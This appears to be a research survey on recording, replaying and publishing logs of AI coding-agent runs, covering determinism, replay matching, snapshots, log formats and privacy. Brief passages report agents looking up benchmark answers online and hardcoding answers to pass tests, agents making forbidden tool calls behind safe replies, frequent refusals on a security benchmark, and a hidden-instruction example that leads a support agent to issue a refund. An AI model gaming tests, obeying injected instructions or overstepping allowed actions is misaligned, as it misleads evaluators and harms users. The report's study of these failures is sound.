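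Two runs can take different paths and still reach the same result. An agent may read the same files in another order, or fix a fault with different code. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that the model Devstral-2 would solve 49.1% of the problems in all five attempts, although its runs also diverged early. The share of runs that follow the same path is therefore a poor measure of how reliably an agent succeeds.

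### Is determinism the right aim?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic output is the wrong goal. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and always choosing the same one presents "one fragile path" as if it were the model's whole behaviour. According to the paper, this hides both failures and abilities that appear only in some attempts. The DeepSWE-preview results support this, because a single fixed run would mark each problem as solved or unsolved without showing that more than a third of them are solved in some runs and not in others. A company that deployed the agent would see the failures later, when a slightly different request led to a different result.

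The objection applies most strongly to running an agent once at temperature 0. It applies less to repeatable runs in general, because SGLang's seeds allow both random sampling and exact repetition. A team can run a task with 20 seeds, see 20 different attempts and then repeat any of them exactly, provided that the tools return the same results.

Debugging depends on this kind of repetition. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of fifty, an engineer who can repeat that run can study the failure instead of waiting for it to happen again. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis, but say that deployed agents need not be deterministic. Exact checks also require repeatability. If the server is deterministic, an auditor can confirm that a given model produced a given text by rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. Otherwise the auditor has to judge whether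 a difference is larger than rounding could explain. Recording the model's responses helps with debugging even when the server is not deterministic, but it doesn't prove which model produced them.

Determinism is much less useful for deciding whether a new prompt or tool makes an agent better. Any change to the prompt puts the agent on a new path, and one success on that path may be luck, even if the team can repeat it exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. A deterministic server would not reduce those numbers, because the passes would need different seeds to be useful.

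## What must a log hold for a run to be replayed?

A run can be repeated without a deterministic server if a log holds everything that could have turned out differently. A program can then go through the run again and take those parts from the log. Debuggers for ordinary software worked this way before coding agents existed. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe rr, a debugger they built for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to deal with faults that are hard to reproduce.

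Replay works because a processor that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs does almost exactly the same thing every time. The engineer chooses which part of the computer to replay, records every input to that part and every source of chance inside it, and later runs it again using the recording. The tool rr replays a program but not the operating system, so it records what the operating system returns to the program, such as the contents of a file or the current time. It also lets only one of the program's threads run at a time and records when it switches between them. During replay, rr gives the program the recorded bytes instead of opening the files again. For programs that do little in parallel, recording and replay each take less than twice the normal time.

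### A boundary around the harness

For a coding agent, the natural boundary is around the harness, an ordinary program that should build the same next prompt whenever it receives the same response. The model, the tools and the user are outside it. If a replay takes the model's responses from the log, the model's randomness doesn't matter.

| What to record | Examples | What the replay uses it for |
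|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Task text, version of the code, container image | Starting the harness and any live tools from the same point |
| Harness | Version, settings, time limits | Building the same prompts |
| Model requests | All messages, tool definitions, model version, temperature, seed | Checking that the replay has reached the same point |
| Model responses | Text, tool calls, errors | Replacing the live model |
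| Tool calls | Name, exact arguments, result or error | Replacing the live tools |
| Outside input | User approvals, clock readings, random identifiers | Giving the harness the same information |
| Scheduling | Order of parallel results, retries, timeouts | Adding text to the context in the same order |

Every entry also needs its position in the run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) store the observed order of events separately from the dependencies between them, because the same dependencies can allow several orders.

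The log should record the settings that the harness actually sent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed runs of Claude models whose logs listed a temperature of zero. But the harness had never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so the runs used Anthropic's default.

The log should also contain full results. Some systems save space or protect data by keeping only a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a text. A hash can reveal that a result has changed, but a replay can't recover the result from it. For example, the open-source recorder for agent runs described in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) can't serve certain tool results in a replay if the user chose a recording level that keeps only their hashes.

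### Three steps, replayed

Take the agent that corrects the misspelled setting `timeot`. It reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, then makes a fourth model call for its closing message. With made-up hashes, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Request | Hash | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of run | | Task, code version, container image, settings |
| 1 | Model: instructions and task | a91f | Call to read `config.py` |
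| 2 | Tool: read `config.py` | 07bc | File text, including `timeot = 30` |
| 3 | Model: the above plus the file text | d230 | Call to replace `timeot` with `timeout` |
| 4 | Tool: edit `config.py` | 5e88 | "1 replacement made" |
| 5 | Model: the above plus the edit result | 63fa | Call to run `pytest` |
| 6 | Tool: run `pytest` | b417 | "3 passed in 0.42s" |
| 7 | Model: the above plus the test report | f05d | "I corrected the setting." |

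To replay the run, an engineer starts the harness with the contents of entry 0. The harness builds its first prompt and tries to send it to the provider. Software between them intercepts the prompt, computes the hash a91f, finds entry 1 and returns the recorded response. The harness then tries to read `config.py` and receives the text from entry 2, although nothing has opened the file. It also receives the recorded results "1 replacement made" and "3 passed in 0.42s" without any edit or test run.

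At the end, the harness has processed the whole run again and the provider has charged nothing. But `config.py` still contains the misspelling, which becomes a problem as soon as part of the replay is live. If the engineer takes the edit's result from the log but runs the tests live, the tests will fail. The engineer has to run the edit live too, or restore a copy of the files saved after it. Luan and colleagues similarly warn that returning a stored success message from an outside service doesn't recreate the object that the original call wrote.

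### Matching a request to its record

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built on *event sourcing*, in which the program computes its current state from a log that it only adds to. Each event in the log has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the part of the system that produced it and the event that caused it, if any. ActiveGraph matches requests by hash. For a model call, it hashes the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format together. For a tool call, it hashes the name and arguments.

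Matching by hash prevents a replay from returning a response recorded for a different request, but it can't distinguish between identical requests. Coding agents often make the same tool call twice and get different results. For example, an agent may run `pytest` with the same arguments before and after an edit. A replay that used the hash alone could return the old failure report after the fix.

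A replay can match requests to recorded results by position. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives each recorded point a name and a count, so the first model call is `agent[1]` and the second is `agent[2]`. Each request gets the recorded result with the same name and count. This still works if someone rewords a prompt, but it can also give a recorded answer to a different question. If changed code asked to edit another file, a replay that checked only the position would return "1 replacement made" for an edit that nobody had tried. Chronicle stops if the code makes more or fewer calls under a name than the log contains, but it can miss a change in their order.

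Luan and colleagues' software checks each request's position and content against the log, and stops at the first difference instead of searching further down. Before comparing, it puts each request into a standard form so that trivial differences are ignored, but someone has to decide which differences are trivial. For example, an early version of Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which would fail an exact comparison. Sorting the tools first would let the replay continue, but it would also hide the fault that made Codex miss the prompt cache. Khatchadourian advises against dropping fields to get a better match.

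### When changed code asks something new

Suppose an engineer adds the sentence "Check the formatting before running the tests" to the agent's instructions and replays the run. All four model requests have different hashes, so none of them, including the first, matches a request in the log. The log contains the model's responses to the old instructions and can't show how it would have responded to the new ones.

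A *strict* replay stops at the first difference from the log and reports it. A *permissive* replay continues, usually by making a live call. In ActiveGraph, loading a run is permissive by default, and requests without a match in the log go to the model and become new events. In strict mode, the system runs the code again and compares each new event with the recorded one. This also exposes code that reads the clock or draws random numbers without recording them. ActiveGraph forbids such code but can't prevent it, and a permissive replay can miss it.

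When NovaFabric reruns a recorded command, by default it treats it as an error if the code makes a request with no recorded response or leaves any recorded response unused. Without the second check, new code that skipped the tests altogether would finish without an error. With the `--permissive` option, NovaFabric continues but still records every difference, and some model calls may go to the real provider.

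Once a live response enters the context, later prompts include its text and rarely match the recorded hashes. From then on, a permissive replay tends to use live responses instead of recorded ones, so its log should mark which entries are new.

Replaying the start of a run from a log saves less money than it seems to, because the live model still has to process the history of the replayed steps. Nakajima writes that when a 200-step run branches at step 150, the first 149 steps are free, but this is true only of the original calls. Suppose an engineer replays the first 30 steps of the earlier 40-step example and runs the last ten live, after the provider's cache has expired. The first live call has to process 80,000 tokens from scratch, and the ten live steps cost about $1.11, more than half the $2.14 for the whole run.

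### Four ways to repeat a run

| Method | Held fixed | Live | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All model responses and tool results | Harness code | Whether the harness still behaves the same way on the recorded inputs |
| Cut-point replay | A chosen part of the record | The remaining calls, with new code if wanted | How a change affects this recorded case |
| Frozen environment | Starting files and tools, or fixed rules for tool results | Model and harness | How much the agent varies when its surroundings don't change |
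| Live rerun | Task and settings | Everything else | How the agent performs under current conditions |

Full replay can't show whether the agent would succeed again, because the model never runs. A live rerun runs everything again, but a different result could come from the model, a tool or a website.

For a coding agent, a frozen environment is usually an isolated container, restored to the same state before every attempt. Tools run normally inside it. Recorded tool results would not be enough, since a live model may try to read a file that it didn't read the first time. Khatchadourian points out that such an experiment needs a rule for calls that aren't in the record.

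The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian used several levels of detail to compare 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 50 cases about faulty data three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the cases, used the same set of tools on 56%, and used the same tools in the same order on 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only one also included a tool call to alert a person.

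Identical tool sequences don't guarantee identical decisions. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, called the same tools in the same order every time, yet its decision changed between runs. The tools' arguments or results might explain why, but the logs didn't record them consistently.

Agreement among all attempts also becomes less likely as the number of attempts grows. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all of *k* independent attempts agree with probability

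0.9^k + 0.1^k

This is 73% for three attempts and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian used three attempts for hosted models and eight for local ones, so those percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Four conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues state four conditions under which their replay reproduces the recorded part of a run:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
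2. Given the same state and the same recorded result, the system always takes the same next step.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay returns a recorded result only after checking the request's position and content, and it also checks each reused part of the run against a stored hash.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic. The four conditions also don't cover memory addresses, network delays or elapsed time, so a replay can meet them all and get through an hour-long run in a second.

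The team tested the method on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. All used DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0. Each replay took everything before the failure from the log and ran the rest live. The original failure recurred in 80.78% of replays and 67.97% of complete reruns. It recurred in all three attempts for 52.43% of cases with replay and 41.42% with reruns.

Replay's advantage was larger when it could reuse more of the run. It was 9.8 percentage points for cases with only two or three reusable events, which made up 71% of the total, and 25.7 points for cases with at least nine. Coding runs usually have far more events, so they might benefit more, but the study didn't test any. Even when the opening was replayed exactly, the live part that followed could differ from the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed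 one for exceeding its limit on requests. A language model classified pairs of failures as the same or different. The team manually checked 72 of these classifications and estimated that at most 7% were wrong.

The study also shows that chance can look like a repair. When the team reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Rerunning the failed runs up to three times, also without changes, "repaired" 6.9% of them. In one of these, the question was how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it was relying on general historical patterns because it had not found the data.

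Replay alone did not make repairs more likely. A single restart from a randomly chosen step repaired 3.73% of the failures, compared with 20.15% when the software chose a step that showed signs of trouble and added an instruction suited to the problem. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the step from that of adding the instruction.

### Turning a failure into a test

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to let teams keep a recorded failure as an automatic test. The developer marks the places where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. Chronicle saves the input and output each time the program reaches one. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which of these calls to take from the record and which to run with the current code.

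One of their examples is a trading agent that receives a request to sell about $1,000 of shares. The model mistakes the dollar amount for the number of shares, so the tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test takes the model's faulty order from the record and runs the trading tool live. The original tool accepts the order, so the test fails. A corrected tool with a limit on order size blocks it, and the test passes.

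A test that took every result from the record would be useless here, because it would return the recorded sale and fail whether or not the tool had been corrected.

The evaluation covers six such incidents, including a refund for the wrong amount and the deletion of a production file. Each has a model call, a tool call and another model call. The cut-point tests rejected all six faulty tools and accepted all six corrected ones. But Chawla and Koul had written the incidents, corrections and tests together, so the results show only that the mechanism works.

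They then made 192 *mutants*, copies of the corrected tools that each contained one small change, such as `>` replaced by `>=`. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants. The tests that took everything from the record caught none, because they never run the tool. Of the 141 mutants that the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved no differently on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action, but a recording tests only one input, so a tool could pass and still accept a slightly different dangerous order.

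Chronicle's full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row and made no model calls. The models were simulated, so these replays don't show how well Chronicle records runs with a real provider. The incidents also contain no loops, retries or parallel agents, which make it hard to match requests to records. Recording in memory added 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. In a separate test with a real model on a laptop, any delay from recording was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

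### Which step caused the failure?

A cut-point replay can also rerun the same model from one step to see whether the outcome was likely or just bad luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this to look for the step that caused a failure. It keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model generate that step again, and continues live to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails.

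Suppose a support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Having the agent redo the confirmation does not undo the refund. Having it redo the decision may prevent the refund, but so may redoing an earlier, harmless step, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step that still makes a clear difference when the agent redoes it.

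Hosted models don't reliably repeat their choices, so Causal Agent Replay reports an *action-match rate*, which is how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. If each step starts from the recorded context, one minus this rate is the chance of a different action at each step, which the earlier example assumed was 2%. The paper gives no rate for a hosted model, though Shah observed that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

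Shah tested the method on small artificial examples with a known cause, and it identified the right step. The tests used simulated tools, and the method does not cover tools that change the outside world. For a coding agent, each attempt would also need its own copy of the files as they were at the chosen step.

### What each of NovaFabric's modes guarantees

Products use the word "replay" for quite different things. NovaFabric's report from October 2026 lists five modes and what each guarantees:

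| Mode | Runs the recorded command again? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Lets the user inspect the record without changing it |
| Semantic | No | Scores recorded responses by the similarity of their text |
| Exact | No | Reports whether the environment and seeds were recorded well enough for an exact repeat |
| Mocked | Yes | Supplies recorded model responses and supported tool results |
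| Intervention | Yes | Replaces chosen model responses; replaced tool results change only the new record |

Some of these names had different meanings a month earlier. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), "exact" and "semantic" both ran the agent again, with the original model or with another one. So a claim that someone replayed a run "in exact mode" is hard to interpret without the version number.

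Mocked mode has also changed since the September paper, which tested a version that supplied model responses but not tool results. In that test, ten replays made no live model calls, but only two finished within five minutes because the other eight were waiting for real network connections. The October version can also supply results from some tools, including those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with that version.

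### Restoring the machine

When tools run live, the files and programs they use must be in the right state. Restoring the code from Git, which stores versions of a project, is often not enough. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task in which part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the project folder. New agents that continued from a full copy of the machine, saved partway through the task, solved it in four of five attempts. Agents given only the saved code changes solved it in none, the same as agents that started from scratch.

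The task was designed to need the database, so the result shows only that such cases can exist. Graviet also works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots the study used. On five ordinary tasks, most of which depended mainly on files, continuing from snapshots succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 when starting again with the same token budget.

One reason was that the new agents received the old machine without the old conversation. In one case, an agent used about 190,000 tokens on a restored machine, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. A replay that continues live therefore needs the conversation and the machine state from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves both after every step. It also forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one step to the next is on disk.

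Such copies can take fairly little time and storage. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving an agent's files and conversation took 4.4 seconds on average, restoring them took 9.7 seconds, and the compressed copy was about 14 MB. These copies leave out running programs. If an agent has started a web server, resetting the agent's files can leave the server using data that no longer matches them, as *DeltaBox* (2026) describes.

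A system can also save the running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, copies a container together with its memory. It closes network connections when it restores the copy. According to the paper, its checks can't guarantee identical behaviour if the agent uses outside services.

### What recordings miss

The most common gap is probably *hidden state*, information that affects a result but isn't part of the recorded request. For example, a harness might put today's date in its instructions. If the log doesn't store the date separately, a replay the next day builds a different first prompt. Exact matching stops there, while matching by position continues without detecting the change. The same problem occurs when a live tool reads a database that has changed since the original run.

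Calls that nobody thought to record are dangerous because they run live during a replay that is supposed to be offline. Chronicle can't detect them, and NovaFabric reports network connections but doesn't block them. Running the replay in a container without network access is a simple precaution, since a forgotten call to an outside service will then usually fail visibly.

Recorders can also fail silently, because many ignore their own errors to avoid interrupting the agent. In an early version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every run, although recording seemed to have worked. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap only by comparing each log with a list of the kinds of event it should have contained. After repairs, the logs contained 65% of the expected kinds on average. NovaFabric could not yet record most of the missing kinds, including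 command-line programs, which are a large part of a coding agent's work.

Streaming complicates replay because providers send a response piece by piece. Chronicle stores only the assembled text, so a harness that starts a tool before the model has finished writing may act in a different order during replay. NovaFabric can replay some types of streamed response and rejects the others.

When an agent makes tool calls in parallel, the log must record their order, as rr does for threads. Chronicle doesn't record tool calls that run at the same time, and Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several agents write to the same log. Until a recording tool supports this, the safest choice is to run the calls one after another while recording, though this slows the run and may change what the agent does.

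The log should also record errors. If a test command timed out in the original run, the replay should produce the same timeout. Chronicle can't yet reproduce errors for results it takes from the log, whereas NovaFabric repeats recorded errors from model providers.

Running a tool live during a replay can do real damage. For example, replaying a run in which an agent deleted a folder could delete that folder again. Chawla and Koul recommend running live tools only in an isolated copy of the environment. NovaFabric sorts live tool calls by what they might change, from nothing to outside services, and requires the user to permit each riskier class separately. It treats every live MCP call as unknown. Calls to a shell tool deserve the same caution, because the tool's name doesn't show whether a command will list a folder or erase it.

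## Which results can others check from a log, and what should be published?

A replay needs a nearly complete log, but readers can check many published results with much less. For example, they can verify what a run cost with only its token counts and a price list. Claims about how an agent usually performs are harder to check, because they need evidence from more than one run, however complete each log is.

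| Result | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Tokens and cost of a run | Token counts by type for every model call, with the model's name |
| Number of tool calls | Every tool call with its arguments |
| Whether the run succeeded | The final code and the tests, or the stored answer and the grading program |
| Duration of the run | Timestamps, which anyone can read but nobody can measure again |
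| Success rate or average cost | Logs of many runs, or fresh runs |
| Difference between two agents | Many runs of both agents on the same tasks |
| Performance with a newer model | Fresh runs |

Recounting tokens takes only simple arithmetic. Srinivasan and Menzies found the 11.7-fold cost error on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) this way, without running any agents. But a recount relies on the provider's token counts, so it can reveal a mistake in adding them up but not an inflated count of hidden reasoning tokens.

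### Grading a run again

*BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry logs, calls grading a stored run again "trajectory rescoring". A fixed grading program reads the stored messages, tool calls and outputs without running the model again. Others can also repeat how the tasks were selected and how the correct answers were calculated, so if two teams get different scores, they can find out which stage caused the difference.

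Regrading a coding agent's work usually means applying the saved patch to the original code and running the tests, which requires the patch and the container image as well as the log. Zhang and colleagues similarly save the attacks that agents write in their Android benchmark and replay each one against a version of the application with a known flaw and a version with that flaw fixed. If the attack works only on the version with the flaw, it must have used that flaw. When the team learns of another flaw, it can check all the old attacks for it without running the agents again.

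The grading rule can change a score considerably. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a standard way to publish agent logs and tests the idea by regrading stored results under different rules. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. The agents passed 34.2% of the time if a pass meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. A large gap is unsurprising here because the two standards are so different.

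The gap between the harnesses SWE-agent and Agentless on SWE-bench Verified depends on how missing patches are scored. With both using GPT-4o, SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 problems and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if those problems are left out. Counting them as failures makes more sense to someone who wants the problems fixed, but a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which rule the researchers applied.

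### Times and costs from a replay

A log records how long a run took but may not show why. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a large difference in running time for one DeepSeek model that arose within a single batch of runs. The cause isn't recorded in the archive, and a replay couldn't reveal it because it skips the original waiting.

A replay has its own cost and duration, and the software may save these over the original run's figures. For example, if a team replayed the 40-step example run to test a change to the harness, the log could end up listing a cost of $0 instead of $2.14, and a duration of a few seconds. If this happened to one in five equally expensive runs, the calculated average cost would be 20% too low.

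The safest approach is to store each replay as a new entry that points to the original run, and to leave the original's cost and times unchanged. If part of the replay was live, the new entry should give the cost of that part separately. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) records whether each result came from a live run or a replay. The suite uses live runs to see how agents behave under realistic variation, and replays to compare systems under controlled conditions.

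### One log is one sample

If an agent solves a task in its only recorded run, its true success rate on that task could still be as low as 5%, since such an agent would succeed one time in 20. After *n* successes in *n* independent runs, the lowest success rate *r* that remains plausible by the same standard is given by

r^n = 0.05

The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on an agent's success rate for a task is 55% after five successes in five runs and 74% after ten in ten. A pass through a whole benchmark contains many tasks, so it measures the agent's average success rate better than its success rate on any one task. But averages also vary. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

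Baltes and colleagues cite a survey which found that 64% of 572 code benchmarks reported a single pass without controlling for randomness. HAL's public logs include only four groups of repeated passes with the same settings, so even someone with all the logs can learn little about how much an agent varies from one pass to the next.

A collection of logs can also mislead if some runs are missing. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular projects for testing and training agents. None showed the number of crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. The team counted one project twice because it handled such runs in two ways. Of the resulting 51 entries, 31 dropped the runs without a visible count, 11 included them in the score, and 9 logged them somewhere else. If 10 of 100 runs crash and 45 succeed, the success rate is 45% if the crashed runs count and 50% if they don't, so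 readers need to know how many runs the researchers started.

### What HAL's public logs revealed

Published logs let people look for things that a score doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 of HAL's run logs with Docent, which uses a language model to flag behaviour that matches a written description. The logs came from the benchmarks AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of research papers from their code).

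In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. In some of these runs, it had located the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The team checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which could reveal false alarms but not cases that were never flagged, so there may have been more than eight. A coding agent without internet access couldn't cheat this way, but it could still write plausible-looking answers directly into its code to pass the tests, as some agents did on SciCode and CORE-Bench.

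The logs also revealed faults in the tests. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but counting every such failure against the agent probably understates its ability. The official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included an agent whose prompt contained real test problems as examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded that agent from their results.

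In the logs, agents that took steps to verify their work, such as writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Verification may have helped, or agents may have had time to verify mainly on tasks that were going well. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that makes agents verify their work on some runs and not on others.

Masters and colleagues got new results from other teams' logs. One source was a safety benchmark that had judged agents by their written replies. In 1,002 of the 4,855 cases with a safe reply (20.6%), the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. In logs from multi-agent systems, failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for successful runs. This fits the pattern of expensive failures in coding agents, but the failed runs may have had harder tasks.

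Logs can also help explain a low score. In the Android benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code refused to continue in 25.0% of its runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues found no refusals in the available logs of the other agents. The two Claude agents' scores therefore reflect the provider's safety rules as well as the models' skill at finding flaws.

### What missing records prevent

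Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records from HAL's logs but used only 20,633, about a third, in their comparisons. They left out four of the 11 benchmarks because outcomes or token data were incomplete, and 42 of the passes they extracted had no recoverable token records. They also excluded passes in which fewer than half of the logged tasks had a recorded outcome. They kept only tasks that the agents had in common, so bad logs explain only part of the reduction.

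When a task's cost in a pass was missing, zero or negative, it was replaced with the median cost for that pass. This keeps the task in the comparison but probably underestimates the total cost, since a few very expensive runs usually push the mean well above the median.

A zero in a log can mean that a run was free or that nobody recorded its cost. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* includes a configuration with no successes and a logged cost of zero, and leaves the zero unchanged. Marking missing costs separately would prevent them from lowering an average.

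Researchers who have time to record only some details should start with those that will be impossible to find later. The archive for *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* lacks complete historical price lists, but it contains token counts, and a reader who knows the provider and the date can usually look up the old prices. The archive also doesn't fully record which version of each hosted model was used, and nobody outside the provider can recover that afterwards.

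### What 22 researchers recommend

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, first posted their guidelines for software-engineering studies in August 2025 and revised them most recently in June 2026. They distinguish between what authors must do and what they should do:

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give the exact name and version, the settings that affect output, and the date of the study | Also give default settings and any checksum or fingerprint |
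| Harness | Describe its design, publish the prompts and summarise the available tools | Publish full tool definitions and configuration files |
| Interaction logs (prompts and responses) | Anonymise sensitive content | Publish in full if privacy allows |
| Runtime traces (tool calls and results) | Describe the file format and tool version if the format is the agent's own | Publish every call with its arguments, result and position |
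| Repetition | | Repeat experiments, report the spread and justify the number of repetitions |
| Time | Report delays that can affect the results, and the hardware or service tier | |

The guidelines require researchers who observe how people use commercial tools to publish the full interaction logs, unless these would expose private information. For agent benchmarks, the guidelines recommend publishing traces of representative runs. These traces, which the researchers select themselves, are enough to show readers how an agent works, but recalculating an average cost or success rate requires all the runs.

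Repeating runs is only recommended, which seems too weak for comparisons between coding agents, given how much identical runs can differ. The advice to reviewers is also lenient, since missing traces are grounds for only minor revisions in most cases. But authors can supply a missing trace during revision only if their harness saved it.

The little evidence on how often researchers share usable records looks discouraging. Baltes and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 papers about language models from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and provided their code or data. The materials for only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

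Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two SWE-bench Verified results for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon on these results, but the published information was not enough to decide whether the two were comparable. One author then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how much they disclosed. The eight papers about agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none received any credit for reporting the cost of running the models.

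The audit is a small pilot. For two of the eight papers, the scorer could read only the abstract and the code repository, and would have missed a cost figure in the main text. The papers introduce benchmarks, and some are several years old. Later papers that test agents on these benchmarks may disclose more.

None of the eight papers identified the exact container image either. Some gave a tag, which is a name such as "latest" that the maintainer can move to a different image. A *digest* is a hash computed from the image, so it always refers to the same contents, and it takes only one line to publish.

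### OpenTelemetry and other log formats

Logs from different agents are hard to combine because each agent has its own format. Baltes and colleagues cite a team that had to convert the logs of three coding agents to a common form before comparing their 120 runs. They recommend open formats where possible, such as OpenInference or the conventions for generative AI in OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does.

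OpenTelemetry records each operation as a *span*, which has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that started it. In an agent's log, every model call and tool call can be a span. A subagent's calls are linked to the call that started the subagent, so a reader can include them in a total or leave them out.

The conventions give the fields standard names. For example, `gen_ai.request.model` is the model the harness requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` is the model that produced the response. These can differ when a provider points a general model name at a new version. `gen_ai.tool.name` identifies the tool, and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` hold the token counts.

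Fields with similar names can still have different definitions. Masters and colleagues note that OpenTelemetry's input count includes cached tokens, whereas Anthropic's field leaves them out. A program that confuses the two definitions can count cached tokens twice, which would raise the input count of the 40-step example from 2.36 million to 4.62 million. Masters and colleagues list a twofold difference caused by this confusion among 37 cases in which two programs calculate different results from the same evidence. A log should therefore state whether its input total includes cached tokens, even if it follows a standard.

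### Secrets and personal data

Coding agents read whatever is in the project, including passwords and customers' names. If an agent prints a file containing an access key at step 5 of a 40-step run, the key becomes part of the context. A log that stores every prompt in full then contains the key in the tool result and in the 35 later prompts, so it has to be removed from all of them.

Baltes and colleagues require authors to anonymise personal identifiers, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark the changed passages clearly. Using the same placeholder for a file or person throughout lets readers see when two steps involved the same one. It also makes replay easier, since the harness will rebuild prompts with the same placeholders in them. The publisher has to recompute the hashes after these changes, or an exact replay will stop at the first altered request. The token counts should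 stay as the provider reported them, even though they no longer match the text exactly.

Zhu and colleagues used a more drastic method for TraceLab, their collection of developers' logs. They replaced the identifiers of users, projects, sessions and tool calls with pseudonyms and removed the text of user messages, tool arguments and tool results. They kept the number of characters in each removed text, the token counts and the timestamps.

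| Question | Full log | TraceLab's public version |
|---|---|---|
| What did the session cost at list prices? | Yes | Yes |
| How long did each tool call take? | Yes | Yes |
| How often did the agent use the shell? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a shell command run tests or search files? | Yes | No |
| Did the agent read the same file twice? | Yes | No |
| Can someone replay the session? | If the log is complete | No |

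This trade-off is good for studying costs and server loads, which is why the team collected the data, but not for judging whether the sessions succeeded. The remaining data still pose some privacy risk, since timestamps linked to a pseudonym show when a person was working. In a team of five, colleagues might easily guess who it was.

A benchmark avoids most of these problems because its tasks are usually public and the researchers control the machine. They can give the agent keys that stop working after the experiment and then publish the full logs. If the logs of some runs must stay private, Masters and colleagues suggest stating what was removed and why, and whether readers are getting a full log, an edited one or only summary data. Researchers can also give access on request to people who agree to conditions.

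Full logs of benchmark runs carry a different risk, because they often contain correct solutions. Future models may learn these in training, and agents with internet access may find them online, as HAL's agents found the answers to AssistantBench. Baltes and colleagues advise benchmark creators to keep some tasks private and to put unique marker strings in the rest. If a model later reproduces a marker, its training data probably included the benchmark. Published logs could include the same markers.

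### Hidden reasoning, closed tools and storage

Claude Code and Codex encrypt the model's reasoning in their logs, so outsiders can't read why an agent took a step. This makes failures harder to explain, though it doesn't prevent a full replay. If an agent ignores a failing test, the log shows the next tool call but not whether the model misread the test report or considered the test irrelevant.

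Commercial agents that run on a provider's servers may show even less. Baltes and colleagues note that users often see only the final answer, not the tool calls that led to it. In such cases, they ask authors to report everything the product shows and state what they could not observe.

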